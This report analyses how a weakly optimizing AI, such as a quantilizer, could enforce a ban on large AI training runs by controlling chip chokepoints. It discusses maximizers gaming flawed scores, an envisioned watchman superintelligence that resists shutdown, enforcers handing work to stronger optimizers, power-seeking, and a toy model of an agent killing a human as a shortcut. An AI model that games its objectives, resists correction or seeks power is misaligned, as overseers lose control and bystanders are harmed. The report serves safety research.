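# Chokepoint enforcement by weakly optimizing AI systems

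## What a weakly optimizing enforcer is, and why chokepoints matter to it

Chokepoint enforcement upholds a prohibition by controlling the few suppliers, sites or intermediaries that the forbidden activity depends on, instead of pursuing everyone who might break the rule. Governments already do this with some weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, restricts precursor chemicals as well as the weapons themselves. If controlling a handful of points prevents most violations, the institution or AI system in charge of them (the enforcer) might not need to be very clever. People who are nervous about making a very clever AI the enforcer could then use one deliberately designed to optimize only weakly.

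This report uses a ban on AI training runs above a set size as its example. A training run is the process by which a model learns from data, and its size, called training compute, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) it uses. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a ban in detail for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group that wants superintelligence halted. It prohibits runs above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Smaller runs are unrestricted. The limit is strict enough that it would have banned the training of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which took roughly 5 × 10^24. The draft also forbids anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents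 (the computing capacity of 16 Nvidia H100 chips) outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their peak speed, in a number format common in training, they would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

No government has adopted this ban, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for it does not exist. The debate in late 2026 is mostly about slowing down. Over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies signed an open letter asking the US government to support tools for pacing automated AI development (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, *How to pace the US frontier*, 2026). Anthropic's chief executive wants speed limits in law but calls stopping or pausing AI both infeasible and undesirable (Amodei, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026). In September, six AI firms signed a voluntary accord with President Trump that covers internal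 controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). Though hypothetical, the ban makes a good test case because every run is clearly either over the line or under it.

### The night watchman

The enforcer could be an AI system with a short list of duties. The philosopher Robert Nozick popularized the idea of a night-watchman state, which protects people from violence and theft, keeps its monopoly on force, and does almost nothing else. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, an essay by an AI alignment researcher, applies this idea to the whole world. A leading coalition, perhaps the United States and China, would agree on a list of duties and then train an artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system well beyond human ability, to carry them out. Each power would get enough access to the training to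 check that the other had not planted a back door.

The watchman's main duty is to keep the peace by stopping invasions and large-scale bioterrorism. It leaves ordinary murders to national police. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the watchman would first warn Russia that the attack would fail. If Russia went ahead anyway, the watchman would destroy the weapons without injuring anyone. It would also prevent rival superintelligences, either by blocking the training runs that might produce them or by auditing the results. And it would resist any attempt to shut it down or alter its aims, except through procedures fixed in advance.

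One worry is lock-in, meaning an early arrangement that nobody can later undo. The essay argues that an enforcer with a limited role decides very little. It keeps the peace and leaves large questions, such as whether to have a world government or how to divide up space, to people who will have had longer to think. The major powers could amend its duties or retire it by consensus.

This reply would be more convincing if the list of duties were shorter. The list also includes blocking premature claims to space, preventing other kinds of lock-in, and stopping underhanded negotiation tactics such as extortion. One commenter objected that these extra duties would make the agreement unacceptable to any government asked to sign it. Another thought a global monopoly on violence came alarmingly close to global authoritarianism, however modest its stated purpose. Both have a point about the full set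 of duties, but the essay also suggests a version with several separate systems, one of which only prevents the deployment of unsafe AI. An enforcer for the training ban would closely resemble that system, since it would uphold only one rule.

The essay limits the watchman's mandate, meaning what it may do and for what purposes, but not its capability. It predicts that peacekeeping will be fairly easy because the watchman will be "by far the most capable AI", and the watchman would improve itself to stay that way. The essay also assumes that developers have basically worked out how to align such systems.

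### Why anyone would want a mild enforcer

A narrow mandate does not limit how hard an enforcer searches for ways to fulfil it. *Mild optimization*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, illustrates this with a system whose task is to paint one car pink. The system scores 1 if at least one car is pink and 0 otherwise, so a second pink car earns nothing. But the system is never completely certain that the first car is pink, so it ranks a plan with a 0.9999 chance of success above one with a 0.999 chance. If it always takes the top-ranked plan, it will keep using energy and materials to make success slightly more likely.

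Suppose the same kind of system enforces the training ban and is scored on the probability that no run above 10^24 FLOP ever takes place. It can achieve most of the possible score by inspecting data centres. The remaining risk comes from less obvious sources, such as a cluster in a disused mine, a future parliament that might repeal the ban, or the engineers who can switch the enforcer off. A system that maximizes its score has a reason to act against all of them.

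Arbital's alternative is an agent that does the job adequately and then stops, which is called mild, soft or weak optimization. This differs from telling the agent to keep its side effects small, because an agent that minimizes side effects as hard as it can will put the same strain on whatever formula measures them. Setting a threshold for success isn't enough either. If the enforcer may adopt any plan with at least a 95 percent chance of success, it may also adopt an extreme plan with a 99.999999 percent chance, or a plan to build a second AI that maximizes. Arbital treats the second possibility as the central unsolved problem, because a capable but unambitious agent may find it easiest to hand the work to a stronger one. An enforcer would be doing this if it commissioned a brilliant AI detective to find hidden clusters.

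How hard an agent is trying can be measured by its optimization pressure, which is how narrowly it selects among possible actions, usually expressed in bits. The idea goes back to *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), which used outcomes instead of actions. Its measure is the base-two logarithm of the number of possible outcomes divided by the number at least as good as the one the agent achieved. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* gives the example of an agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, so the result is log₂(8/2) = 2 bits.

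An enforcer's optimization is easier to measure by counting actions. The measure starts with a base distribution, the range of actions that, say, human inspectors would ordinarily take in the same position. An agent that chooses from the best fraction q of that range exerts log2(1/q) bits of optimization. Choosing from the better half takes 1 bit, from the best hundredth about 6.6 bits, and from the best millionth about 20. A quantilizer, which picks at random from the best fraction q, is a formal design built on this idea.

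A weakly optimizing enforcer does not habitually search through a vast number of plans for the one that scores highest. It can still be intelligent. An enforcer that imitates a competent inspector picked at random exerts no optimization pressure, but it can read a power meter. It can also be powerful, just as a customs officer can impound a very expensive shipment by following the manual.

The case against that habit is statistical. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* gives an example with ten possible actions. Five are really worth $10 each, and the agent's estimates of them are off by about $2. The other five are worth minus $20 each, and the estimates are off by about $100. The estimates are unbiased, but the agent picks the action that looks best, which is usually a bad one that it has greatly overestimated. With normally distributed errors, this happens about nine times in ten. Adding more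 options makes the problem worse, because the largest error tends to grow with the number of options.

A goal that people write for an AI is likewise an estimate of what they want. "No run above 10^24 FLOP" stands in for something like "no catastrophe from AI, and the rest of life left alone", and a wide search tends to find plans that satisfy the written goal but violate the intended one. According to Arbital, nobody has convincingly stated the exact conditions for the curse, and in some simple cases picking the highest score is still the best policy. The tendency is nevertheless a decent reason to avoid more search than a task needs. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Minimality principle*, turns it into a design rule for the first advanced AI: choose the plan that requires the least dangerous thinking from the system, even if another plan looks less risky in a conventional sense.

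### Evaders search too

An evader is a state, firm or group that tries to break the prohibition without getting caught. Unlike the enforcer, it will search as hard as it can for ways to do so. Rules have this problem even when no AI is involved. Arbital gives the example of a requirement that banks hold 3 percent capital reserves. Once the rule is in force, accountants rearrange balance sheets to show as much capital as possible under the legal definition, and the figure becomes a worse guide to whether the bank is sound. Like a maximizer pursuing its goal, evaders find ways to satisfy a rule's wording without serving its purpose. Under the training ban, some would try to present one large run as several small ones, and others would rent chips through several companies in different countries.

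Dean and Larsen (2026) found the same problem in a gentler scheme, described in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They want AI companies to log what their chips are doing and publish the share used to make models more capable. They judge their baseline method too fragile to verify a real slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to attack the method. With additional auditing, they think the error could be held to about 6 percent. The pressure might also come from the enforcer's own sponsors. One commenter on the night-watchman essay expected the founding powers to be tempted to secretly seek a decisive advantage, so the enforcer would have to watch them constantly too.

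This looks fatal for a mild enforcer. The evader needs only one gap and can search a million schemes to find it. An enforcer that picks at random from the best tenth of what inspectors ordinarily do will not foresee the scheme that works. If enforcement is a contest of ingenuity, the enforcer must be at least as ingenious as the most ingenious evader, and the case for mildness fails.

Chokepoints let an enforcer avoid a contest of ingenuity with evaders. The million schemes differ in their shell companies, cover stories and shipping routes, but they all need a large number of advanced chips. An enforcer that counts chips as they leave the factory does not have to examine those differences or guess which scheme a buyer has in mind. This works only if everyone must pass through the chokepoint and nobody can quickly build a way around it.

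*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI chips meet these conditions, at least roughly. It compares computing power with the other inputs to AI, mainly data and algorithms, and gives four properties that make computing power easier to govern.

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a large building that needs permits and a grid connection.
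- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, whereas anyone can copy a published algorithm. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s and failed.
- It is quantifiable. Inspectors can count chips and look up how many operations each performs per second. Nothing comparable exists for the talent of researchers.
- Its supply is concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips when they wrote. TSMC in turn depended on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produced.

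Sastry and colleagues acknowledged that an operator could put a data centre underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what its chips are computing. They also warned that better algorithms would let developers do more with less computing power, that some dangerous specialized models need little of it, and that controls give people a motive to design around them. The properties describe an industry in the early 2020s, and they can change.

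### Five tasks

Even with good chokepoints, enforcing the ban involves several jobs, and we have no reason to expect them all to need the same amount of optimization.

1. Controlling supply. The enforcer has to know how many advanced chips the factories produce and who receives them. Is that bookkeeping, or do smugglers and new manufacturers turn it into detective work?

2. Checking declared sites, the computing facilities whose location and chips are on the enforcer's register. An inspector there must tell a forbidden training run from permitted work, such as running a finished model for customers. How far can a fixed procedure get when the operator wants to mislead it?

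3. Searching for undeclared sites. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, power-consumption data, whistleblowers, inspections at short notice and the work of intelligence agencies. How large does a hidden site have to be before routine methods find it?

4. Stopping violators. The means run from withholding chips, through sanctions, to disrupting a project by force. What should the enforcer do about a violator that will not back down, and is there anything to the claim that no weak system could do this job?

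5. Revising the rule. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, took this as very bad news for agreements that rely on verifying compute, since unmonitored clusters might soon be enough to do damage. A reply pointed out that "most" leaves room for the strongest models to have used more. Either way, a limit that is safe one year may be too loose the next. Who should move it, and how much foresight does moving it well require?

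## What a weakly optimizing agent can guarantee

Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the quantilizer in a 2016 workshop paper and proved a limit on how much unintended harm it can do.

A quantilizer uses a base distribution D, a score U and a fraction q between 0 and 1. D(a) is the probability that, say, a human inspector would take action a, and U(a) estimates how well that action serves the stated goal. The agent ranks the actions by score and works down from the top until the actions it has passed add up to probability q under D. It then picks one of them at random, with probability proportional to D(a). An action above the cut-off therefore gets probability D(a)/q, and an action below it gets zero. If an action straddles the cut-off, it gets the remaining probability.

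With q = 1, the agent imitates the inspectors. As q approaches zero, it behaves more and more like a maximizer, except that it never does anything an inspector would never do.

Suppose an inspectorate suspects that a registered data centre is hosting a forbidden training run, and its staff would respond in one of five ways. Each response's score is the chance that no forbidden run finishes at the data centre. The numbers are invented.

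| Response, best score first | Inspectors | Quantilizer, q = 0.25 | Quantilizer, q = 0.01 | Maximizer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage the regional power grid | 0.1% | 0.4% | 10% | 100% |
| Cut off the site's power | 0.9% | 3.6% | 90% | 0 |
| Visit unannounced and check the chips | 24% | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| Ask the operator for its logs | 35% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for more evidence | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

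The score mistakenly leaves out the hospitals on the same grid. The maximizer sabotages the grid every time. At q = 0.25, the quantilizer nearly always visits the site, as its designers intended, but at q = 0.01 its behavior becomes alarming.

### The limit on hidden harm

No action in the table became more than four times as likely at q = 0.25, or more than a hundred times as likely at q = 0.01. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely, because the agent only discards the low-scoring actions and scales up the probabilities of the rest by at most that factor. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) states this as a lemma: Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q, where Q(a) is the probability that the quantilizer takes action a.

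Let c(a) be the harm from action a that the score leaves out. When inspectors act as they normally would, this harm averages k = Σ D(a)c(a). The quantilizer's expected hidden harm is Σ Q(a)c(a), which is at most k/q because each Q(a) is at most D(a)/q. Halving q adds one bit of optimization and doubles this limit. MIRI's *New paper*, the institute's announcement of Taylor's result, points out that a 0.1-quantilizer's expected hidden harm is at most ten times the inspectors' average. For a 0.01-quantilizer, the limit is a hundred times the average.

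The ceiling holds even if nobody knows what c is. The designers may have overlooked hospitals, a treaty, or something nobody has thought of yet. But the ceiling depends on what human inspectors would do in the same situation. If an evader builds its cluster underneath a hospital, an ordinary power cut becomes deadly, which raises k for human inspectors and therefore raises the quantilizer's ceiling.

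Taylor also proved that no other agent with the same ceiling on expected harm can expect a higher score. An agent that keeps its expected harm below k/q, however the harm is distributed across actions, cannot give any action a probability above D(a)/q. If it did, an adversary could put all of the harm on that action and break the limit. A quantilizer gets the highest expected score under these caps because it gives each action its maximum probability, starting from the top of the ranking, until the probabilities add up to 1.

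The guarantee depends on the agent choosing at random. Carey observes that an agent that instead maximizes a weighted sum of the score and resemblance to human behaviour can settle on one fixed action, and that where the actions form a continuum, any single action has zero probability under D. The possible loss then has no limit.

The proof allows hidden effects to be very bad but not unboundedly good. If they can be good up to some limit c (now a single number), Carey calculates that the ceiling rises from k/q to k/q + (1/q − 1)c, where k is the inspectors' average net harm. At q = 0.25, the new ceiling is 4k + 3c.

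Suppose that one inspection in a million accidentally starts a war and another one in a million prevents one. The inspectors do no net harm on average, so k is zero. An agent that ranks inspections by the number of illegal chips found might make the first kind four times as likely and never carry out the second, and it would then do net harm on average. Carey shows that, if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only pure imitation keeps any guarantee. If the harms are limited and the benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either imitation or full optimization, not from a quantilizer.

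The condition seems reasonable for an enforcer that counts chips at a factory, since a routine count is unlikely to do enormous good by accident. It is much harder to believe for decisions about sanctions or military force, where large unplanned effects, both good and bad, are normal.

### Easy targets and hard ones

How useful this is to an enforcer depends on how often ordinary inspectors already succeed. Let p be the share of ordinary actions that achieve the goal, weighted by how often inspectors take them, and assume the agent ranks every successful action above every unsuccessful one. If p is at least q, the agent chooses only among successful actions. If p is less than q, successful actions make up a fraction p/q of those it chooses from. The chance of success is therefore min(1, p/q).

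Suppose inspectors at a known chip factory do a proper count a quarter of the time (p = 0.25) and otherwise accept the company's figures. A quantilizer with q = 0.25, or 2 bits, does the proper count every time, and its hidden harm is at most four times the inspectors' average. If one in a million of the inspectors' decisions leads to some disaster, the quantilizer's risk is at most one in 250,000.

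Finding a hidden data centre takes much more optimization. Suppose one ordinary action in a million would reveal it. The same quantilizer would find it with a probability of four in a million. To be certain of finding it, the agent needs q = one in a million, or about 20 bits of optimization, which raises the ceiling on harm to a million times the inspectors' average. Since the inspectors' risk of disaster is one in a million, the ceiling on the agent's risk is 100 percent, so it rules nothing out.

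Certainty requires q no larger than p, so the ceiling is at least 1/p times what inspectors do, or at least 100 times when p = 0.01. An enforcer might accept that ceiling for harmless work, such as comparing shipping records, but refuse it for armed raids.

The formula also assumes that the agent ranks actions correctly, which is a much stronger assumption for the hidden site. Any competent agent can tell that a proper count is better than a phone call, but ranking places to look correctly requires already knowing where the site is. An agent that can't tell the places apart will succeed no more often than the inspectors, whatever its q.

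The base distribution describes what inspectors would do *with the same information*, so a report of a warehouse with an unexplained 20-megawatt power supply might raise p from one in a million to one in three. Better information raises the chance of success without any extra optimization by the agent that acts on it, although somebody still has to get the information. A chokepoint helps in the same way, because inspectors can check what left one building instead of searching the world for the chips.

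Evaders will try to spoil the ranking, for example by feeding false readings to the enforcer's sensors. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) studies an agent that may see falsely high rewards in some states of its environment. Its quantilizing agent tries every state, then stays in one chosen at random from those with observed rewards above a threshold. This agent's loss is small if only a small fraction of states is corrupt, whereas an agent that picks the state with the highest observed reward may well pick a corrupt one. An enforcer can also choose at random among highly ranked actions, but it can't try every action first, and an evader with a large budget can corrupt more than a few readings.

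### Ten decisions in a row

These figures all apply to a single decision. Suppose the agent makes ten linked choices and quantilizes each at q = 0.25. If inspectors would follow a particular sequence of choices with probability P, the agent may follow it with probability up to 4^10 × P, or about a million times P. If the harm lies in that sequence, the ceiling on expected harm rises from four times the inspectors' level to about a million times.

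Dividing the search for a hidden site into modest steps doesn't make it safe, because ten choices of 2 bits each add up to 20 bits, the same as one very narrow search. If the search takes ten steps and inspectors get each one right a quarter of the time, their chance of completing it is 0.25^10, just under one in a million.

The agent could instead quantilize once, over complete ten-step plans. This restores the fourfold ceiling for the whole plan but leaves only 2 bits for all ten steps, so the chance of success falls back to about four in a million. Arbital mentions a similar weakness, that a quantilizer will probably fall short of good long-run outcomes if they are very improbable as things stand. An enforcer whose goal is "no violation anywhere for fifty years" would have this problem.

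The millionfold ceiling is often far too pessimistic. If the enforcer inspects ten unrelated factories and the harm of each visit depends only on that visit, each does at most four times its usual harm, so the total is also at most four times its usual level. This fourfold limit may not hold when the harm comes from a combination of actions. For example, one customs hold delays a shipment by a day, but a government may see ten holds in the same week on shipments to its country as a blockade.

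Vanessa Kosoy extended the good case in 2018 using a Markov decision process, a standard model in which each action moves the agent from one state to another with known probabilities. She assumed that the unknown harm is a sum of penalties, each of which depends only on the agent's current state. Total expected harm then depends only on how often the agent visits each state. Kosoy's agent seeks high reward minus a term based on the largest ratio between its own visits to any state and the visits a reference policy (here, the inspectors) would make. If that ratio is at most four, the expected hidden harm is at most four times what it would be under the inspectors, however many decisions there are. Kosoy also gave an algorithm that finds such a policy in polynomial time.

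The assumption is not enough when an agent quantilizes each step separately and the steps affect one another. Increases in probability can multiply across steps, so the agent can still end up in a state that inspectors almost never reach. The model's states also have to include whatever matters. If a state records only "shipment held today", ten holds against one country look like ten small harms. Adding a running count of holds per country makes the blockade a rare state that the agent is heavily penalized for entering.

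*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) presents a toy model of how fast linked steps can go wrong. An agent has to build a tower of N bricks near a clumsy human. At each step it places a normal brick or a wobbly one, with probability 1/4 each, and about half the time it does nothing. With probability 10^-20 it presses a button that kills the human and also places a normal brick. The human will knock over any tower that contains a wobbly brick. Once he is dead, wobbly bricks are fine too, so every later step is twice as likely to work. Among attempts that finish a 75-brick tower, more than 99 percent include the murder. In a second version, wobbly bricks never cause a problem, so killing the human gains nothing, and murder stays unlikely until the tower reaches about 10^20 bricks.

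For an enforcer, the button could be any step that makes all the later steps easier, such as secretly gaining access to the network of every cloud company. This is a real danger, but the model is much further from mild optimization than it looks. Kwa requires a finished tower, so the agent in effect selects the best 10^-42 of all attempts, which is about 140 bits of selection. A quantilizer that chose among complete 75-brick plans at q = 0.25 would press the button with probability at most 3 × 10^-18, but it would also almost never finish the tower.

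### Handing the job to a stronger optimizer

A satisficer, an agent that accepts any plan above a fixed threshold, has no safeguard against building a maximizer. Arbital describes satisficing as reflectively consistent, because a satisficer would accept a plan to build another satisficer, but not reflectively stable, because it would just as readily accept a plan to build a different kind of agent.

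A quantilizer has some protection against this. As MIRI explains, maximizing is an excellent way to satisfice but not necessarily a good way to quantilize. Unlike a satisficer, a quantilizer has a cap on how likely it is to take each action. If inspectors would hand their work to a maximizer in one decision out of ten million, a 0.25-quantilizer does so in at most four out of ten million, however high the maximizer would score.

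This works only if delegation is rare in the base distribution. An inspector who has a powerful AI agent on her computer may give it work every morning. A quantilizer based on her behaviour would treat delegation as ordinary, and would delegate even more than she does if delegation scored well. The designers would have to record inspectors who work without such tools, or remove delegation from the base distribution. Removing it works in principle, since an action with probability zero stays at zero, but someone has to decide what counts as delegation. Arbital warns that ordinary planning has many places where taking the highest-ranked option is as easy as taking a random good one. For example, an inspector who asks a spreadsheet for the cheapest route has already run a small maximizer.

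An enforcer's managers can also add optimization from outside. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares three ways a language model system can come to exploit mistakes in its evaluation: through training, through selection among its outputs, and through changes to its standing instructions. The value of q limits only the selection among outputs. If managers rewrite the enforcer's instructions every month and keep whichever version catches the most violators, they add bits of optimization that q does not limit. Wahi proposes keeping separate evidence of how well the task is going, independent of the score.

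### When a quantilizer is really a maximizer

A more basic objection is that a quantilizer is roughly equivalent to a maximizer limited to short instructions. If every possible strategy is written as a string of bits and the base distribution is uniform over those strings, any particular n-bit instruction appears at the start of a random string with probability 2^-n. A quantilizer with q of about 2^-n will therefore do roughly as well as a maximizer that can write n bits. The maximizer will also do roughly as well as the quantilizer, because n bits are enough to pick out one good strategy from a long list of random ones. An n-bit instruction can do a lot of damage if it is "walk to that computer and type in this program", since the program could itself be a maximizer.

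*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends its general results on power-seeking to quantilizers with a uniform base distribution. Roughly, if most possible outcomes are open only to an agent that has first gained resources, then for most goals, most of the top fraction of outcomes will also require gaining resources. Choosing at random from that fraction therefore doesn't remove the tendency to seek power.

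Whether the objection applies to the enforcer at the factory depends on the base distribution. At q = 0.25, the equivalent maximizer may write 2 bits, so it can choose one option out of four. If the options are random motor commands for a robot, all four will make it twitch on the floor. Getting a useful 1,000-bit plan out of random commands would require a q of around 2^-1000, which makes the ceiling on harm meaningless. The objection is correct in this case, and it rules out building the base distribution from everything the enforcer's hardware can physically do. If the options are instead things that competent inspectors might do, the inspectors have already supplied most of the competence. The 2 bits pick the best of four sensible ideas, and nothing in the argument shows that this would lead to a takeover.

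A language model trained on human behaviour is a more realistic source, though it falls between these extremes. Jermyn (2022), in *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, imagines asking such a model to describe how a good person would do a task, drawing many answers and keeping the best. The model may occasionally imitate someone who mistakenly believes he is good. Asking for an "extremely capable" person makes the answers more useful but also more dangerous, and a narrow enough selection might favour answers that imitate a deceptive AI posing as a human expert. Jermyn concludes that quantilizing adds little, because it makes the model more dangerous to the extent that it makes it more powerful. One reader replied that a quantilizer should be compared with a maximizer, not with the unfiltered model. For an enforcer, the reply seems right as long as somebody has good reason to trust the unfiltered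 model. If one sampled inspector in a thousand takes bribes, the quantilizer may behave like him up to four times in a thousand.

Stronger selection also requires many more samples. A 2-bit selection needs roughly four samples per decision and a 20-bit selection roughly a million, so an enforcer that stays within the safe range uses little compute.

The version that needs the least computation draws N actions and keeps the one with the best score. An action can be chosen only if it appears among the N draws, so its probability is at most N × D(a), and four draws have the same fourfold cap as q = 0.25. Four draws are less reliable, however, because if a quarter of ordinary actions succeed, all four will fail 32 percent of the time. To come close to the certainty in the factory example, the agent would have to draw a large sample, say a thousand, and choose at random from the best quarter.

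### What experiments have found

In the most direct test of quantilizers, now seven years old, Carey gave agents a flawed score in each of three simulated control tasks.

- In *Mountain Car*, a car sits between two hills and should reach the finish as quickly as possible. The flawed score rewarded being far to the right.
- In *Hopper*, a simulated robot should stay upright and move forward. The flawed score rewarded leaning forward.
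- In *Video Pinball*, the agent should score points without trapping the ball between two bumpers, where it bounces indefinitely. The flawed score counted the points and ignored the trick.

People supplied 901, 3,835 and 380 demonstrations respectively. An imitator learned from all of them, while the quantilizers learned only from the fraction q that ranked highest on the flawed score, with q ranging from 0.5 to 0.01. A third kind of agent learned by trial and error to maximize the flawed score.

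Each maximizer exploited its proxy reward: the car parked on the right-hand hill, the robot leaned forward and fell over, and the pinball agent trapped the ball. Quantilizers did better than the maximizers by the true measure in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in *Hopper*, at q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than the imitator in *Mountain Car* and *Video Pinball*. Carey's abstract somewhat overstates these results when it says that quantilization outperforms the baselines.

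The pattern doesn't match the theory very well either. Quantilizers did best in *Hopper*, but of the three tasks only *Video Pinball* meets the condition for Taylor's guarantee, because its hidden effect can only be bad. Carey points out that a trained agent only approximates the ideal quantilizer and sees only a sample of the base distribution. A shortage of data may have made this worse, since the best 1 percent of 380 pinball games is about four games. With five training runs per setting, the experiments are decent evidence that quantilizing reduces cheating compared with maximizing, but weak evidence that it improves on the people it copies. An enforcer needs that improvement whenever p is below 1.

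Nobody seems to have repeated this test with current models, but researchers have tested close relatives of the quantilizer. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) trained agents to control traffic, set pandemic policy and regulate blood glucose, and tuned a language model with human feedback. In each case, the flawed score tracked the true goal as long as the agent behaved normally. In traffic, for example, higher average speed usually means shorter journeys. When an agent maximized the score alone, the score stopped tracking the goal and the results were worse than those of ordinary behaviour. Penalizing departures from ordinary behaviour prevented this and still allowed improvement in all four settings.

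The usual penalty compares the agent's individual actions with ordinary ones. Laidlaw and colleagues found that comparing the situations the agent ended up in with ordinary ones worked better. In some settings, they struggled to find any action-based penalty that stopped the cheating and still left room for improvement. Kosoy's mathematics points to the same conclusion. For an enforcer, this suggests auditing where a series of decisions has led as well as whether each decision looked normal.

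*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies the best-of-N method, which generates N answers from a language model and keeps the one with the highest score. The method is subject to Goodhart's curse when the score is accurate only for typical answers. The paper proposes subtracting a penalty for unusualness from each answer's score. This discourages strange answers but, unlike a quantilizer's cap, depends on a detector that can recognize them.

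Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reported that most methods for limiting optimization had not been tested in frontier AI. The notable exception was a method in which a trusted overseer rewards an agent for plans that look sensible, regardless of their results. The *Quantilization* reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosted much of this discussion, still describes the quantilizer as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

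## When controlling a few suppliers or intermediaries is enough

The mild enforcer at the chip factory succeeded because ordinary inspectors already did a proper count a quarter of the time, a figure invented for the example. In a real trade, how often ordinary action succeeds depends heavily on how many separate routes lead from the raw inputs to the forbidden result. Graph theory has a standard way of counting these routes.

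### Counting the routes

A forbidden activity can be modeled as a network of dots and arrows. Each dot is a company, site or person that handles something the activity needs, and each arrow is a sale or delivery. A route is a chain of arrows that ends in a violation. The enforcer wants to control enough dots that every route runs through at least one dot it controls. Mathematicians call the smallest such set the minimum cut.

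An imaginary chip trade has one toolmaker, three factories, 300 resellers and 10,000 buyers. All the factories need the toolmaker's machines, any reseller can buy from any factory, and any buyer can buy from any reseller. There are therefore 3 × 300 × 10,000, or nine million, routes. All of them start at the toolmaker, so the minimum cut is one. If the toolmaker is out of reach, the enforcer must control all three factories, all 300 resellers or all 10,000 buyers. Controlling only two factories would leave three million routes open through the third.

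In 1927 the mathematician Karl Menger proved that the size of the minimum cut equals the number of routes in the largest collection in which no two routes share a dot. All nine million of the evader's routes pass through the toolmaker, so by Menger's count they give the evader no more freedom than a single route would.

A single change can make controlling a few suppliers insufficient, even without new technology. If one factory learns to build its own tools, the minimum cut rises to two, the toolmaker and that factory, which is still easy to manage. But if thousands of people who own old chips start selling them to the resellers, controlling the toolmaker doesn't affect those chips, and the smallest set that closes every route becomes all 300 resellers. If the owners also sell directly to buyers, the enforcer has to control either every buyer or the toolmaker and every owner, which means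 thousands of targets instead of one.

Counting dots also treats them all as equally easy to control, which they aren't. The usual fix is to score each dot by how hard it is to control and look for the cut with the lowest total. For example, the toolmaker might score 50 because it sits in a country that wants large concessions, while each factory scores 10 and each reseller scores 1. The three factories are then the best choice, with a total of 30, and the toolmaker is second best.

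The drawing leaves out stockpiles. If the toolmaker stops selling, the factories keep making chips with the machines they have, and if the factories close, the resellers still have chips in their warehouses. The further upstream the enforcer cuts off supply, the longer the trade can continue using existing machines and stock.

An enforcer also has to consider legitimate customers. It rarely wants to shut a toolmaker down, since the same machines make chips for phones and hospitals. It wants the toolmaker to serve legitimate customers and refuse bad ones, but the toolmaker has little idea what a buyer three steps away does with a chip. The 300 resellers know much more about their buyers. An enforcer therefore often has to choose between working through a few suppliers who know little about how the chips are used and many resellers who know more.

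### Gatekeepers and their alternatives

Lawyers have thought about this choice for a long time, because the law often punishes people who could have stopped a crime without committing it themselves. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, asked when it should do so. His cases range from accountants and lawyers whose clients commit fraud to employers who hire illegal immigrants. He gave four conditions for making a gatekeeper responsible:

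1. The misconduct is serious, and no practicable penalty on the wrongdoers themselves would deter it.
2. Gatekeepers don't already have enough reason of their own to stop it.
3. Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever the wrongdoers want and wherever else they could take their business.
4. Legal rules can get gatekeepers to detect the misconduct at a reasonable cost.

For chokepoints, the reliability condition causes most of the trouble. A bank that turns away a criminal prevents nothing if another bank accepts them. Gilson (1990) met the same difficulty when considering whether lawyers could act as gatekeepers against lawsuits that clients bring for strategic reasons. He examined whether lawyers could detect such suits and would want to refuse them, and whether clients would let them. A client who can easily find another lawyer doesn't have to accept a refusal.

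An alternative that doesn't exist today may exist next month, so the conditions must account for how quickly each side acts. Let r be the time the enforcer takes to find and close a new route, and s the time the evader takes to open another. If the two keep taking turns, a route is open for a share r/(r + s) of the time. Suppose the enforcer needs a day to take down a website and the evader needs ten minutes to put up a new one. A site is then up more than 99 percent of the time, and the enforcer is wasting its effort. If the evader needs two weeks, the share falls to about 7 percent. When the evader keeps spare routes ready, s is zero until they run out.

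Both r and s matter more than the enforcer's ingenuity. An enforcer can lower r by doing routine work promptly, but s depends mostly on the trade.

### Three banks behind most of the spam

Around 2010, spammers sent huge numbers of emails advertising drugs, fake watches and pirated software. Each sale needed a domain name, a web server, a way to take card payments and somebody to ship the goods. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues examined which of these the sellers would find hardest to replace.

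Researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months, sorted the shops behind them by operator, and attempted 120 purchases. Sellers' banks authorized 76 of the payments, and the researchers' card issuer could see which bank had handled each one. Only 13 banks handled these payments, and three of them served over 95 percent of the spam-advertised goods in the study.

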